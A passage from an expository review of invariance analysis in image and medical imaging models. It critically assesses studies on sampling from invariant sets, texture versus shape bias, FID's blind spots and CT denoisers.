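To measure both properties directly, Rousselot and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the invariant sets in advance. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. For each image they drew a background colour c, which consists of one number each for red, green and blue, and gave the digit the colour (c + 0.5) mod 1. "Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, so the background (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) goes with the digit colour (0.2, 0.0, 0.6). A pixel of brightness b, such as a grey one at the edge of the digit, gets a blend of the two:

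v = (1 − b) · c + b · ((c + 0.5) mod 1)

For b = 0.5, this gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.35).

The subject model reverses the colouring. In each channel it computes

b = (v − c) / (((c + 0.5) mod 1) − c)

For the edge pixel, the red channel gives (0.45 − 0.7) / (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.5, as do green and blue. On the background (0.5, 0.7, 0.7), where the digit colour is (0.0, 0.2, 0.2), the same edge pixel becomes (0.25, 0.45, 0.45), which also decolours to 0.5 in every channel. The two coloured images therefore produce the same grey digit. But if the digit on the first background had a red value of 0.3 instead of 0.2, its brightest pixels would decolour to 0.8 in red and 1 in the other channels, and the image would be outside the invariant set. After decolouring, an autoencoder that loses almost no information turns the image into a list of numbers, h.

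The invariant set of an image thus contains the same digit in every correctly matched pair of colours. The set has three dimensions, one for each channel of the background colour, and its members follow the distribution from which the researchers drew c. In each channel, 60% of the draws cluster around 0.7, 35% around 0.5 and 5% around 0.1, so a generator that neglects rare members would miss the smallest cluster. The fiber loss shows whether the colours match and the digit has kept its shape. The KL divergence between the samples' background colours and the known distribution measures consistency.

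Rousselot and colleagues compared guidance with several kinds of conditional generator, including invertible networks and diffusion models. The conditional diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models were clearly the most consistent. When trained without the fiber loss, all the conditional generators had about the same fidelity. Guidance came much closer to the target, and it was only slightly less consistent than the conditional diffusion models, as long as its pretrained diffusion model was trained only on correctly matched colours.

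They then guided a diffusion model trained on digits whose two colours they had drawn independently. This imitates the common situation where the generator was trained on a wider variety of images than the subject model. Fidelity was still high, but consistency fell, even though the backgrounds in the training images had exactly the right distribution. It fell because guidance can correct a mismatch by changing either the digit or the background. Suppose an unfinished image has a red value of 0.7 in the background and 0.45 in the digit. Lowering the digit to 0.2 brings the fiber loss to zero, but so does raising the background to 0.95, a value it almost never has in the real data. An analyst who uses a generator trained on broad data should therefore be more cautious about how often a feature appears among the samples than about whether it can appear at all.

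The leakage test was also possible only because the answer was known. In that test, the changing target did not narrow the samples' spread of colours. A sampler that just reproduced the original would have zero fiber loss and a perfect pooled distribution, so neither measure would detect the copying. The leakage test is convincing for colour in small pictures of digits, but it has no equivalent for ImageNet, where nobody knows the right amount of variety.

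In other fields too, testing a sampler on a problem with a known answer can reveal that its samples are too similar. *Measuring Effective Data Resolution in Guided Diffusion Posteriors* (2026) uses a heat-flow problem in which 128 unknown values must be inferred from 12 sensor readings, and a formula gives the exact distribution of the solutions. A standard sampler ran for 150,000 steps but produced the equivalent of only about 40 independent samples, and their spread was two to eight times too small. After the researchers adapted the sampler's steps to the shape of the problem, the standard deviation of its samples was within 0.6% of the exact value. In invariance analysis, a sampler with too little spread would make a subject model appear to preserve far more than it does, even if every sample had a fiber loss of zero.

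Passing the colour benchmark is only modest evidence that a reconstruction method works on photographs, though. The benchmark's invariant sets have three dimensions, while those of the 1,000-class photo classifier described earlier have at least 149,528.

### What a fiber loss shows on real images

With real photographs, the fiber loss has no natural scale. Multiplying every number in a representation by ten would raise the loss a hundredfold, although the model had lost no more information. Rousselot and colleagues therefore compare the loss with two baselines. One is the fiber loss of the nearest neighbour, the image in the dataset whose representation is closest to the original's. The other is the loss of an augmented original, the same picture after random alterations of the kinds used to train DINOv2.

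| Images | Subject model | Nearest neighbour | Augmented original | Guided samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DINOv2 | 1,225 | 440 | 273 ± 4 |
| ImageNet | Inception | 123.9 | 94.9 | 34.8 ± 0.7 |
| Cue conflict | DINOv2 | 1,069 | 946 | 487 ± 3 |
| Cue conflict | ResNet | 74.9 | 101.3 | 38.1 ± 0.7 |
| CheXpert | BiomedClip | 23.3 | – | 4.9 ± 9.9 |
| CheXpert | ConvNeXt | 10.9 | – | 1.2 ± 0.0 |
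| CheXpert | Qwen vision encoder | 17.8 | – | 5.5 |

(Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.)

The samples have a lower loss than every available baseline. In DINOv2's representation, a sample is closer to the original than either the nearest other photograph or an augmented copy of the original is. This supports the researchers' argument that sampling can show things about a model that a search through the dataset would miss. But the gap looks larger than it is because the losses are squared. The distances themselves are about 16.5 for the samples, 21 for the augmented copy and 35 for the nearest other photograph, so a sample is still almost half as far from the original as a different photograph is. The augmented baseline also isn't very stable. On the cue-conflict images, the augmented copy was further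 from the original than the nearest other photograph was in ResNet's representation.

The table has no threshold for counting two representations as identical, so the losses cannot prove that the model ignores a particular difference. If putting a collar on a dog moved DINOv2's representation by a distance of 5, samples 16.5 away from the target could appear both with and without collars, even though the representation would contain information about the collar that a later layer could use.

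The loss is easier to interpret when the representation is a classifier's output. For the two X-ray classifiers, BiomedClip and ConvNeXt, Rousselot and colleagues converted the loss into probabilities and found that the samples differed from the originals by less than one percentage point on average, summed over all five diagnoses. This conversion can hide a large fiber loss. For example, raw scores of −6 and −8 contribute 4 to the loss, but both correspond to a probability below 0.3%. Whether that difference matters depends on how the scores are used. The average can also hide bad samples. For BiomedClip, the spread is twice the mean, which suggests that some samples differed from the originals by much more than the average.

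As a different check, Bordes and colleagues ranked 50,000 validation images by how close their representations were to each sample's, and looked up the rank of the original. For two of their image models, the average ranks were 1.00 and 1.01, so the original almost always came first. This rules out gross errors, but a sample's representation can be far from those of all the images and still be slightly closer to the original's than to the rest.

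*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) sets an explicit criterion for accepting a reconstruction. The researchers generated metamers for models of vision and hearing by gradient descent from noise, and accepted a metamer only if it met two conditions. First, its activations had to match the original's far better than those of random pairs of training examples match each other, on three measures. Second, the model had to make the same decision about the metamer and the original. For models trained without labels, the researchers added a simple classifier to test this. The first condition is lenient, since two photographs of similar dogs would probably meet it too, but the matches they achieved were typically much better than it required, with correlations close to 1. The second condition is useful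 because it tests something the model does, but a classifier with a few hundred labels can make the same decision about very different representations.

### The search method affects the finding

Even a sampler with perfect fidelity returns only a few members of an enormous set, and which ones it returns depends on how it searches. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tested this by changing only the regulariser. For each model, they took 100 images and used gradient descent to turn noise into images with nearly the same representations. One version had no regulariser. A second favoured natural-looking results by requiring the match to hold under small changes of colour, scale and angle. A third pushed the result to look unlike the original.

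The score is the share of reconstructions that are closer to the original than to the starting noise. LPIPS measures this closeness by using a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people.

| Subject model | No regulariser | Natural-looking | Deliberately unlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard training | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
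| VGG16, adversarial training | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 51% | 46% | 14% |

(The first three models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and the last on ImageNet. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that they fool it less often.)

The adversarially trained VGG16 appears to share a fair number of people's invariances when the analyst uses the natural-looking regulariser, but almost none without a regulariser. With the third version, nearly every model fails. Nanda and colleagues think such choices are the main reason earlier papers disagreed about whether the later layers of networks learn humanlike invariances. They recommend searching without a regulariser when comparing models.

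These scores are rough. They vary a lot with the version of LPIPS, by 35 percentage points either way for the ResNet50 without a regulariser. The third version of the search maximises the LPIPS distance from the original, and the researchers then score the result with LPIPS, so low scores are partly built in. The researchers surveyed people only about the images made without a regulariser, and for those images LPIPS underestimated the ResNet50. People placed 99.5% of its reconstructions closer to the original, compared with 54% for LPIPS.

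The three searches don't contradict each other, because one invariant set can contain both images that resemble the original and images that don't. The images deliberately made to look unlike the original show that bad members exist, but none of the searches estimates how common they are among realistic images. That would require samples from p(x | h). Leaving out the regulariser does not make a search neutral. For the standard ResNet50 that Nanda and colleagues illustrate, the result still looks much like the noise the search started from.

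Some findings hold up when the method changes. Nanda and colleagues found that changing the starting noise had little effect on their conclusions, and Feather and colleagues report that people recognised late-layer metamers poorly whichever optimisation procedure produced them.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for the most extreme images they could find. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), starts from a reference image and one unit of the network, such as the output that scores "cup". It then searches for an image x that does two things at once:

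maximise ‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x_ref)‖ and minimise |a(x) − a(x_ref)|

Here φ_k is the representation at a chosen layer k, which can also be the pixels, and a is the unit's activation. The search needs no gradients. An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the best of 50 candidates, for up to 500 rounds. One candidate outranks another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one, so the researchers do not have to decide how to weight the goals.

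Tausani and colleagues compared SnS images with metamers made from the same 120 photographs. At a late layer of a standard ResNet50, the SnS images were on average 858 units from the original and the metamers 357, while two natural photographs of the same category were 385 apart. The metamers were therefore only 7% closer to the original than another photograph of the same kind of object, so it is doubtful that they belong in an invariant set. Tausani and colleagues describe the metamers as far closer to their originals than natural photographs are to each other. This is true in their adversarially trained network, where the distances are 8 and 239, but not in the standard one.

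The two methods also led to opposite conclusions about depth. Moving from a middle layer of the standard network to a late one reduced the share of metamers that other standard networks could classify from 94% to 31%, but raised the share of SnS images they could classify from 48% to 78%. This is partly because the methods use the chosen layer differently. A metamer has to match the original at that layer, whereas an SnS image has to differ from it there and match only at the single output unit. A single number constrains an image much less than a whole layer does, so SnS explores a different and much larger invariant set. The search strategy alone therefore cannot explain its greater distances.

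Even at that one unit, the match is loose. When Tausani and colleagues started from images synthesised to excite the unit as much as possible and maximised the difference in pixels, its activation fell by 34% on average. The search stopped early if at least 90% of the candidates excited the unit as strongly as the most effective of about 1.2 million natural photographs. Many runs reached the limit of 500 rounds without meeting this criterion, although most of the final images still produced activations in the top 0.1% for natural images. "Invariant" here means that the network still strongly detects a cup, which may be what a neuroscientist wants to know, but it doesn't mean that the representation is unchanged.

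### Checking an apparent invariance

Suppose that samples for a photograph of a dog show a collar in some images and none in others. Before concluding that the model ignores collars, an analyst has to check whether the samples are really in the invariant set. The basic check is to compute the fiber loss of each sample, not just the average, and compare it with the baselines. The analyst can then refine the samples and see whether collars still appear in only some of them as the loss falls. The refinement should adjust an autoencoder's code and not the pixels, because Rousselot and colleagues found in the colour benchmark that pixel changes exploited tiny blind spots in the subject model's own autoencoder. Once the samples have suggested collars as something to test, the analyst can also settle the question more directly with an ordinary transformation test, which adds collars to real photographs,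 changes nothing else, and measures how far the representation moves.

The generator may also have added or removed the collar by mistake. This would not matter if the match were exact, because the model would then be insensitive to the collar, whatever caused the change. But matches are approximate, and a generator that cannot draw collars will leave them out even when h records them. If the method uses an autoencoder, the analyst can encode and decode the original photograph without changing the code. Any difference between the original and the result must then come from the autoencoder. Work on CT scans has the same problem. If the method uses a diffusion model, the analyst can repeat the experiment with a generator trained on other images, as Bordes and colleagues did with their street maps. They also compared their samples with the nearest training images to check that the generator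 was not reproducing memorised photographs.

Drawing more samples cannot reveal members of the set that the prior never produces, and every generator excludes something. Tausani and colleagues chose an older generator because they feared that a modern diffusion model would add photorealistic detail that the units they were studying do not encode. But their images lacked the fine repetitive patterns that typically excite standard networks. The analyst can look for missing members by changing the generator's training data or by running real images through the subject model.

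The X-rays of patients whose heart is on the right show why this is worth doing. Rousselot and colleagues generated images from Qwen's representation of such an X-ray, and the heart appeared on the left. The fiber losses were about 5.5, comparable to those for ordinary patients, so these samples were no further from their target than usual. But an equally realistic X-ray with the heart on the right might have had a much lower loss, which would mean that the encoder does record the heart's position. Running more real X-rays of the condition through the encoder would help to test this.

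## What has invariance analysis shown about image-recognition models?

Few published findings about image models have passed all of these checks. The evidence ranges from numerical scores on thousands of samples to a dozen pictures that the researchers judged by eye.

### Glasses in face recognition

An early finding concerns FaceNet, a face-recognition network that reduces a photograph of a face to a list of 512 numbers. Software compares two photographs by the distance between their lists. Lists for photographs of the same person should be close together whatever the pose, lighting or hairstyle.

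Rombach and colleagues used their invertible network to draw 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers of FaceNet, and measured how much the samples for each photograph differed from one another. The variation grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that FaceNet discards most of its information in the deepest layers. The samples from those layers also showed the face in a wider range of poses, which is what a developer would want.

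Glasses did not vary like this. When Rombach and colleagues averaged the samples for a person wearing glasses, the glasses were still visible in the average at every layer. If half the samples had lacked them, the average would have shown them only faintly. The researchers concluded that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity, and called this a weakness.

This is the opposite of excessive invariance, because FaceNet retains information it should discard. However, the samples can't show how much the representation changes when someone takes the glasses off.

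Rombach and colleagues changed one property of a face at a time (hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age or smile), decoded the new picture and ran it through FaceNet. On average over the test set, changes to gender and glasses shifted FaceNet's representation particularly far. The researchers took this as a sign that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who have put on glasses.

That goes further than the measurement supports. A face-recognition system fails only if the distance crosses its threshold for deciding that two photographs show different people, and they did not test whether it did. The edits also changed properties they were not meant to change. Changing the gender changed the length of the hair, and ageing a face made its hair thin and white, because the method had learned which properties go together in its training photographs. Editing the glasses may also have changed other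 things. Photographing a hundred people with and without glasses would settle the question, and the samples are a good reason to try it.

### What networks discard as they learn

The clearest measurement in the same paper comes from a toy problem. Rombach and colleagues trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, on handwritten digits with random colours for the digit and the background. The right answer depends only on the digit's shape. At 20 points during training, they calculated how much of the variation in each property a late layer's representation accounted for.

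| Property | After 4,000 training steps | After 36,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit it is | 2.6% | 36.1% |
| Background colour | 38.4% | 2.8% |

Early in training, the samples for a picture of a 7 showed various digits on nearly the same background. Later they showed sevens on various backgrounds. Most of the change happened between 10,000 and 15,000 steps, and the digit score rose along with the classifier's accuracy.

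This is strong evidence that the classifier learned the right invariance, because the researchers knew which properties should matter and computed each score from 10,000 samples. The result also shows that SqueezeNet had lost most of the colour information by the layer they examined, rather than carrying it to the final classification step and ignoring it there.

Bordes and colleagues saw a similar order in a network trained on ordinary photographs with VICReg, a method that needs no labels. After one pass through the training data, the samples for a parrot were vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the samples had much clearer shapes.

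VICReg randomly alters each photograph and trains the network to give the altered copies similar representations. Bordes and colleagues also trained a version with cropping as the only alteration. A simple classifier that used this network's representations got 95% of the training images right but only about 20% of new ones. The samples for a guitar had its colours but nothing of its shape, which suggested a reason for the gap. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so the network could presumably match them without learning about shape.

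### Do self-supervised encoders ignore the changes they were trained on?

VICReg and other self-supervised methods learn from unlabelled images. Their training rewards a network for being invariant to alterations of an image, which usually include cropping, mirroring and changing the colours. Bordes and colleagues call it "an often restated but mistaken belief" that the finished network is invariant to them.

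During training, such a network has two parts. The backbone does most of the processing, and a small network on top, the projector, turns the backbone's output into the representation that has to stay the same when the image is altered. After training, developers discard the projector and use the backbone alone because it works better. In the four models that Bordes and colleagues compared, a simple classifier was about ten percentage points more accurate on ImageNet with the backbone's representations than with the projector's.

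The samples help to explain the gap. When Bordes and colleagues conditioned their diffusion model on the backbone's representation of an animal, the samples hardly varied, even in the animal's pose and size. They varied a lot when the model used the projector's representation. The researchers then altered a photograph. For two of the backbones, DINO and SimCLR, the samples reflected changes in scale, from colour to grey, and in the background colours. The projectors seemed to have lost information about the last two. So most of the invariance that training requires is in the projector, which developers discard, while the backbone keeps details that other tasks can use.

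This explanation fits Barlow Twins, another of the four models, less well. Its projector samples looked much like its backbone samples, except that the projector samples varied more in colour, yet its accuracy gap was about as large as the others'. Evidently, information that a classifier needs can become harder to use without visibly disappearing from the samples.

Four years later, Rousselot and colleagues reported a similar result for DINOv2, a more recent self-supervised model. Their guided samples kept the orientation of the original image and the position of its main object, which they present as confirming the earlier finding. The two papers agree on the general point but not quite on position, because Bordes and colleagues found that the backbones of DINO and SimCLR appeared to ignore vertical shifts. Network design may explain the difference. The older backbones end by averaging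 their signals over the whole image, which removes much of the information about where things are, whereas DINOv2 processes an image as a set of patches with known positions.

Both groups judged these properties from a small number of pictures, but the distances given earlier support the judgments about DINOv2 without relying on a generator. Randomly altering a photograph in the ways used for training moved its representation about 60% as far as replacing it with the nearest other photograph in the dataset. If DINOv2 were invariant to those alterations, the representation would hardly have moved.

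### Training with and without labels

Bordes and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on labelled photographs. Its samples varied much more in their backgrounds and in the style of the object. This makes sense because a network that only has to name the object doesn't need to retain other details.

This comparison is uncertain because some of the extra variety could come from samples that missed their target. In the ranking test described earlier, the original's average rank was at most 1.16 for the self-supervised backbones but 5.65 for the network trained on labels. Bordes and colleagues suggest that training on labels gives all pictures of one class similar representations, so even a small miss can let other images rank ahead of the original. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the misses added to the variety.

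The two kinds of training also led to different results under attack. Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that a classifier would label it a lion, then drew samples from the altered photograph's representation. Samples from the network trained on labels showed a lion even when the alteration was too small to notice, while samples from the self-supervised networks showed dogs until people could see the alteration.

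Rombach and colleagues had earlier traced a similar attack through the layers of a larger network, ResNet-101. The attack made the network classify a Siamese cat as a mountain lion, and the pictures decoded from successively deeper layers changed gradually from one animal to the other. Such an attack therefore changes most of the information that the later layers receive, not just the final classification. But both groups used a simple one-step gradient attack and showed its effects on only a few pictures. A stronger attack might also succeed against the self-supervised networks.

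### Texture and shape

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape. (A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image.) Their test used cue-conflict images, for example the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe it, the benchmark has 1,280 such images in 16 categories. A model's shape bias is

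n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of images for which it names the shape and n_t the number for which it names the texture.

Rombach and colleagues looked for the same bias in 2020 by sampling images from the last layer before the class scores in two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on versions with the textures replaced by those of paintings. Samples from the ordinary network showed the matching object when its input was a patch of texture, but not when its input was a picture with the original texture replaced. The network trained on the altered photographs recovered objects from their shapes, and even from sketches.

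They presented this as further support for the texture hypothesis, but the evidence consists of example pictures without a score. Their image generator, BigGAN, was also built to generate objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it tends to produce a recognisable object even from a representation that contains little information about one.

Rousselot and colleagues returned to the question with cue-conflict images. They drew samples from DINOv2 and from a standard ResNet-50 at its final pooling layer, the last stage before the class scores. They then ran a separate classifier, ConvNeXt-L, on the original images and the samples. It gave the correct shape label for 25% of the originals and 35% of the DINOv2 samples.

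DINOv2 cannot have added shape information that the originals lacked, so the rise probably occurs because DINOv2 records the shape fairly well and the diffusion model redraws it in a style that is easier for ConvNeXt-L to classify. The ten-point rise therefore depends on the generator and the classifier as well as on DINOv2.

It is also unclear how many images the 25% and 35% cover. The preference scores in the same experiment leave out every image for which ConvNeXt-L named neither the shape nor the texture. If these percentages do too, ConvNeXt-L still named the texture in 65% of the DINOv2 samples counted, so it would be odd to call DINOv2 biased towards shape. The images left out could be the majority. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

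### Where does the ResNet lose the shape?

Rousselot and colleagues report that the ResNet-50's preference for texture "is not yet expressed in the final pooling layer". They infer that the representation still contains information about shape, but that the last step, which turns 2,048 pooled numbers into 1,000 class scores, does not use it. This is possible because a linear step of that size must ignore at least 1,048 dimensions.

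Rombach and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion about the same layer of the same kind of network. The two results may not conflict, because a representation can contain both enough texture to suggest one object and enough shape to identify another. But the newer claim compares a preference at the pooling layer, measured by ConvNeXt-L's labels for generated samples, with a preference at the output, measured by Geirhos and colleagues' tests on the original images. Drawing samples from both stages of one ResNet and scoring them in the same way would be a fairer test.

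Earlier evidence of another kind supports part of the claim. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained simple classifiers to read shape or texture from a frozen ResNet-50. Just before the final pooling step, these classifiers identified texture with 80.9% accuracy and shape with 66.2%, so shape was largely available. Accuracy on shape fell across the pooling step, which suggests that some of the shape information is lost before the network's last step.

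A network may not use the shape information found in one of its layers, and may not even have learned it through training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could read shape and texture well above chance from untrained networks. In an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, they identified both with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

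### Is the texture bias real?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding of texture bias that both sampling experiments were designed to examine. They point out that the textures in cue-conflict images contain colours and pieces of outline, and cover the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

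Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut 800 ordinary photographs into squares and shuffled the squares, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape or a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. In other versions of the photographs, they smoothed the texture with a filter that preserves edges, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered photographs. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that each retained.

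| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this dependence. This fits the ResNet samples from Rousselot and colleagues, which preserved local structure better than the overall layout but contained more than texture. The pictures by Rombach and colleagues can also be read as showing a dependence on local shape, because a patch of texture can contain local shapes.

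However, the 6 × 6 shuffle was a stronger disruption than the smoothing filter. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the filter left 52% of the texture information. Removing more of a cue should reduce a network's performance more, so the gap between 28% and 80% exaggerates the difference in reliance on shape and texture. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce each cue without eliminating it and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

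Kim and colleagues agree that the cue-conflict images are flawed but criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture. The 88 people in their own study agreed fairly well about the shapes in cue-conflict images but poorly about the textures. Kim and colleagues also object to the bias formula because it gives the same score to a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

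Rousselot and colleagues list the texture bias of convolutional networks among the known results that their method rediscovers, but their data don't support this very well. They measured the texture preference in ConvNeXt-L on the original images, which didn't require drawing any samples. More interestingly, they found that the ResNet's pooled representation contains more shape information than the texture hypothesis would suggest.

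### What FID overlooks

Invariances also matter when researchers use one network to judge another, as they do with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The representations that FID compares come from the stage just before Inception's class scores. Software computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, a table of how the numbers vary together, for the real images and for the generated ones:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

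The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. If Inception produced only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, if that number had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for real images, and a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for generated images, the FID would be 2² + 1² = 5.

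Rousselot and colleagues drew samples from Inception's invariant sets to find errors that FID misses. They used the version of Inception supplied with the PyTorch software library, and scored the samples with both that version and the one for which FID was designed. They also ran ConvNeXt-L on the samples and counted how often its top five answers included the original image's class.

| Images | FID, original Inception | FID, PyTorch Inception | ConvNeXt-L top-5 accuracy |
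|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided diffusion samples | 26.21 | – | – |
| Real ImageNet photographs | – | – | 95.62% |
| Samples matched to DINOv2 | 28.34 | 29.68 | 81.24% |
| Samples matched to PyTorch Inception | 33.52 | 3.81 | 51.48% |

The score of 3.81 is unsurprising, given what guidance had matched, but the score of 33.52 is more informative. By the original version's measure, these images were further from real photographs than unguided ones, and the PyTorch version's measure barely reflected this. Software differences don't explain the gap, because the two versions' scores were only 1.34 points apart on the DINOv2 samples.

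Rousselot and colleagues nevertheless defend the use of Inception for FID, because they saw "no concerning qualities" in the pictures or the ConvNeXt-L accuracy. But the top-five accuracy was 51.48%, so for nearly half of the samples, a strong classifier did not include the original's class among its five best guesses out of 1,000. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) points out that the representation used for FID is one linear step from Inception's class scores. If the samples matched that representation exactly, Inception would give them the same class scores as the originals. ConvNeXt-L would then be detecting changes of class that Inception misses, as would be expected if Inception were excessively invariant.

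There are less worrying explanations. The samples did not match their originals exactly, and were on average a little more than half as far from them as the nearest other photograph was. Inception might therefore have classified some of the samples differently, and the paper does not report its accuracy on them. Guidance may also have added odd patterns that confused ConvNeXt-L but would not confuse a person. The DINOv2 samples suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since they were made with the same diffusion model but accuracy fell by 14 points for them and by 44 for the Inception samples. Running Inception on its own samples and asking people what the pictures show would help to decide between these explanations. For now, the accuracy figure is evidence against the researchers' conclusion.

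Inception learned to recognise objects, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that this kind of training encourages a network to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that FID also depends on how software resizes and compresses the images, and that degrading images can improve their score.

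Some of FID's blind spots come from reducing a whole set of images to its mean and covariance, not from Inception's invariances, so samples from Inception's invariant sets would not reveal them. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their mean and covariance matched those of real photographs, without requiring any single image to match a photograph. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID of 24.7 was better than the 58.6 for a set of real photographs. The real photographs scored badly because FID is inflated for small sets. When Chen compared real images with other real images in another test, the FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000.

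*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that, when the real images are very diverse, FID can get worse as individual generated images get better. The same thing happened when DINOv2's representations were used in place of Inception's, so replacing Inception with a better network would not solve every problem with FID.

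## What has invariance analysis shown about medical imaging models?

A diagnosis can depend on a detail a few pixels wide, so it matters which details a medical imaging model ignores. Researchers have sampled from the invariant sets of networks that remove noise from CT scans, of chest X-ray classifiers, and of the vision encoder in a system that answers questions about images. The CT study is the most thorough.

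### Why a CT denoiser has to ignore part of its input

A CT scanner builds cross-sections of the body from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Lowering the current in the X-ray tube exposes the patient to less radiation, but fewer X-rays reach the detector, so the image has more grain and streaks. Developers train denoising networks to remove them. They collect pairs of images of the same slice, a low-dose image x and a high-dose image y, and adjust the network f until f(x) is as close as possible to y on average.

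Many different noisy images can come from the same clean one. Eulig, Jäger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reconstructing and analyzing the invariances of low‐dose CT image denoising networks* that a good denoiser must therefore be invariant to some features of its input. But small anatomical structures can look a lot like noise. Suppose a crude denoiser replaces every three neighbouring pixels with their average. The readings (8, 12, 10) and (11, 9, 10) both become 10, which is right if the tissue is uniform and only the noise differs. But (0, 30, 0), which could be a thin blood vessel crossing dark lung tissue, also becomes 10. A radiologist who saw only the output could not tell the vessel from uniform tissue.

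To find out whether real denoisers lose anatomy like this, Eulig and colleagues used 50 chest exams from a public dataset. Its makers had simulated scans at 10% of the normal dose by adding noise to the scanner's measurements. The researchers trained on 35 patients, validated on 10 and tested on 5. They split the data by patient because neighbouring slices of one chest are nearly identical, so splitting by slice could have put almost the same images in both the training and test sets.

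The analysis covered four denoisers. CNN-10 is an early three-layer network trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel. RED-CNN is deeper but trained in the same way. WGAN-VGG and DU-GAN are each trained against a second network that learns to distinguish denoised images from real high-dose ones, which pushes the denoiser towards realistic textures. DU-GAN's denoiser has the same structure as RED-CNN, so any difference between those two comes from the training.

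### Separating the autoencoder's errors from the denoiser's

The study uses the invertible network of Rombach and colleagues, which works on an autoencoder's compressed code instead of the image itself. This had made the results of a 2022 pilot harder to interpret. In their slides on the pilot, *Reconstructing Invariances of CT Image Denoising Networks using Invertible Neural Networks*, Eulig, Ommer and Kachelrieß report that two denoisers seemed to be invariant to some anatomical features, but that the autoencoder's incomplete representation of the scans might explain some of this.

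If the autoencoder's code omits a small vessel in a scan, the vessel will appear in some of the decoder's samples and not in others, even if the denoiser would have preserved it perfectly. An error this small hardly matters when analyzing an image classifier, which is invariant to much larger changes, such as a different background or animal pose. But a denoiser removes little apart from noise, so its anatomical invariances can be as small as the autoencoder's errors, and the pilot could not distinguish them.

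In the later study, Eulig and colleagues give the denoised image ŷ = f(x) to both halves of the autoencoder:

z = E(x, ŷ) and x̂ = D(z, ŷ)

The code z now only has to describe what ŷ lacks. If the denoiser kept the vessel, the decoder can copy it from ŷ into every sample. If the denoiser lost it, the vessel can only come from the code, and the invertible network will vary it from one sample to the next. The new autoencoder's reconstructions were very similar to the original scans. An otherwise identical autoencoder without access to ŷ removed or invented many structures.

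Sampling otherwise works as in Rombach and colleagues' method, with ŷ as the representation, and takes about 23 milliseconds once the networks are trained.

The change reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because nothing forces the decoder to copy every structure in ŷ. Each denoiser also needs its own autoencoder, which makes comparisons between denoisers less fair. The prior is also narrow. Eulig, Ommer and Kachelrieß say in *Explainable AI for CT* that the pilot produces only images that are likely under the autoencoder's training distribution. An autoencoder trained on 35 patients will have seen very little unusual anatomy.

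### Finding anatomical changes among the noise

For each denoiser, Eulig and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 1,000 random crops from the test scans. As they expected, the samples differed mainly in their noise. Comparing pixels could not show whether the anatomy also differed, because the noise hid any anatomical differences. They instead compared the images with two methods that each turn an image into a list of numbers that should depend more on anatomy than on noise.

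One way reuses the autoencoder that has no access to ŷ. Noise is harder to compress than anatomy, so its code should mostly describe anatomy. If z is the code of the original scan and z̃ that of a sample, their cosine similarity is

cos(z, z̃) = z · z̃ / (‖z‖ ‖z̃‖)

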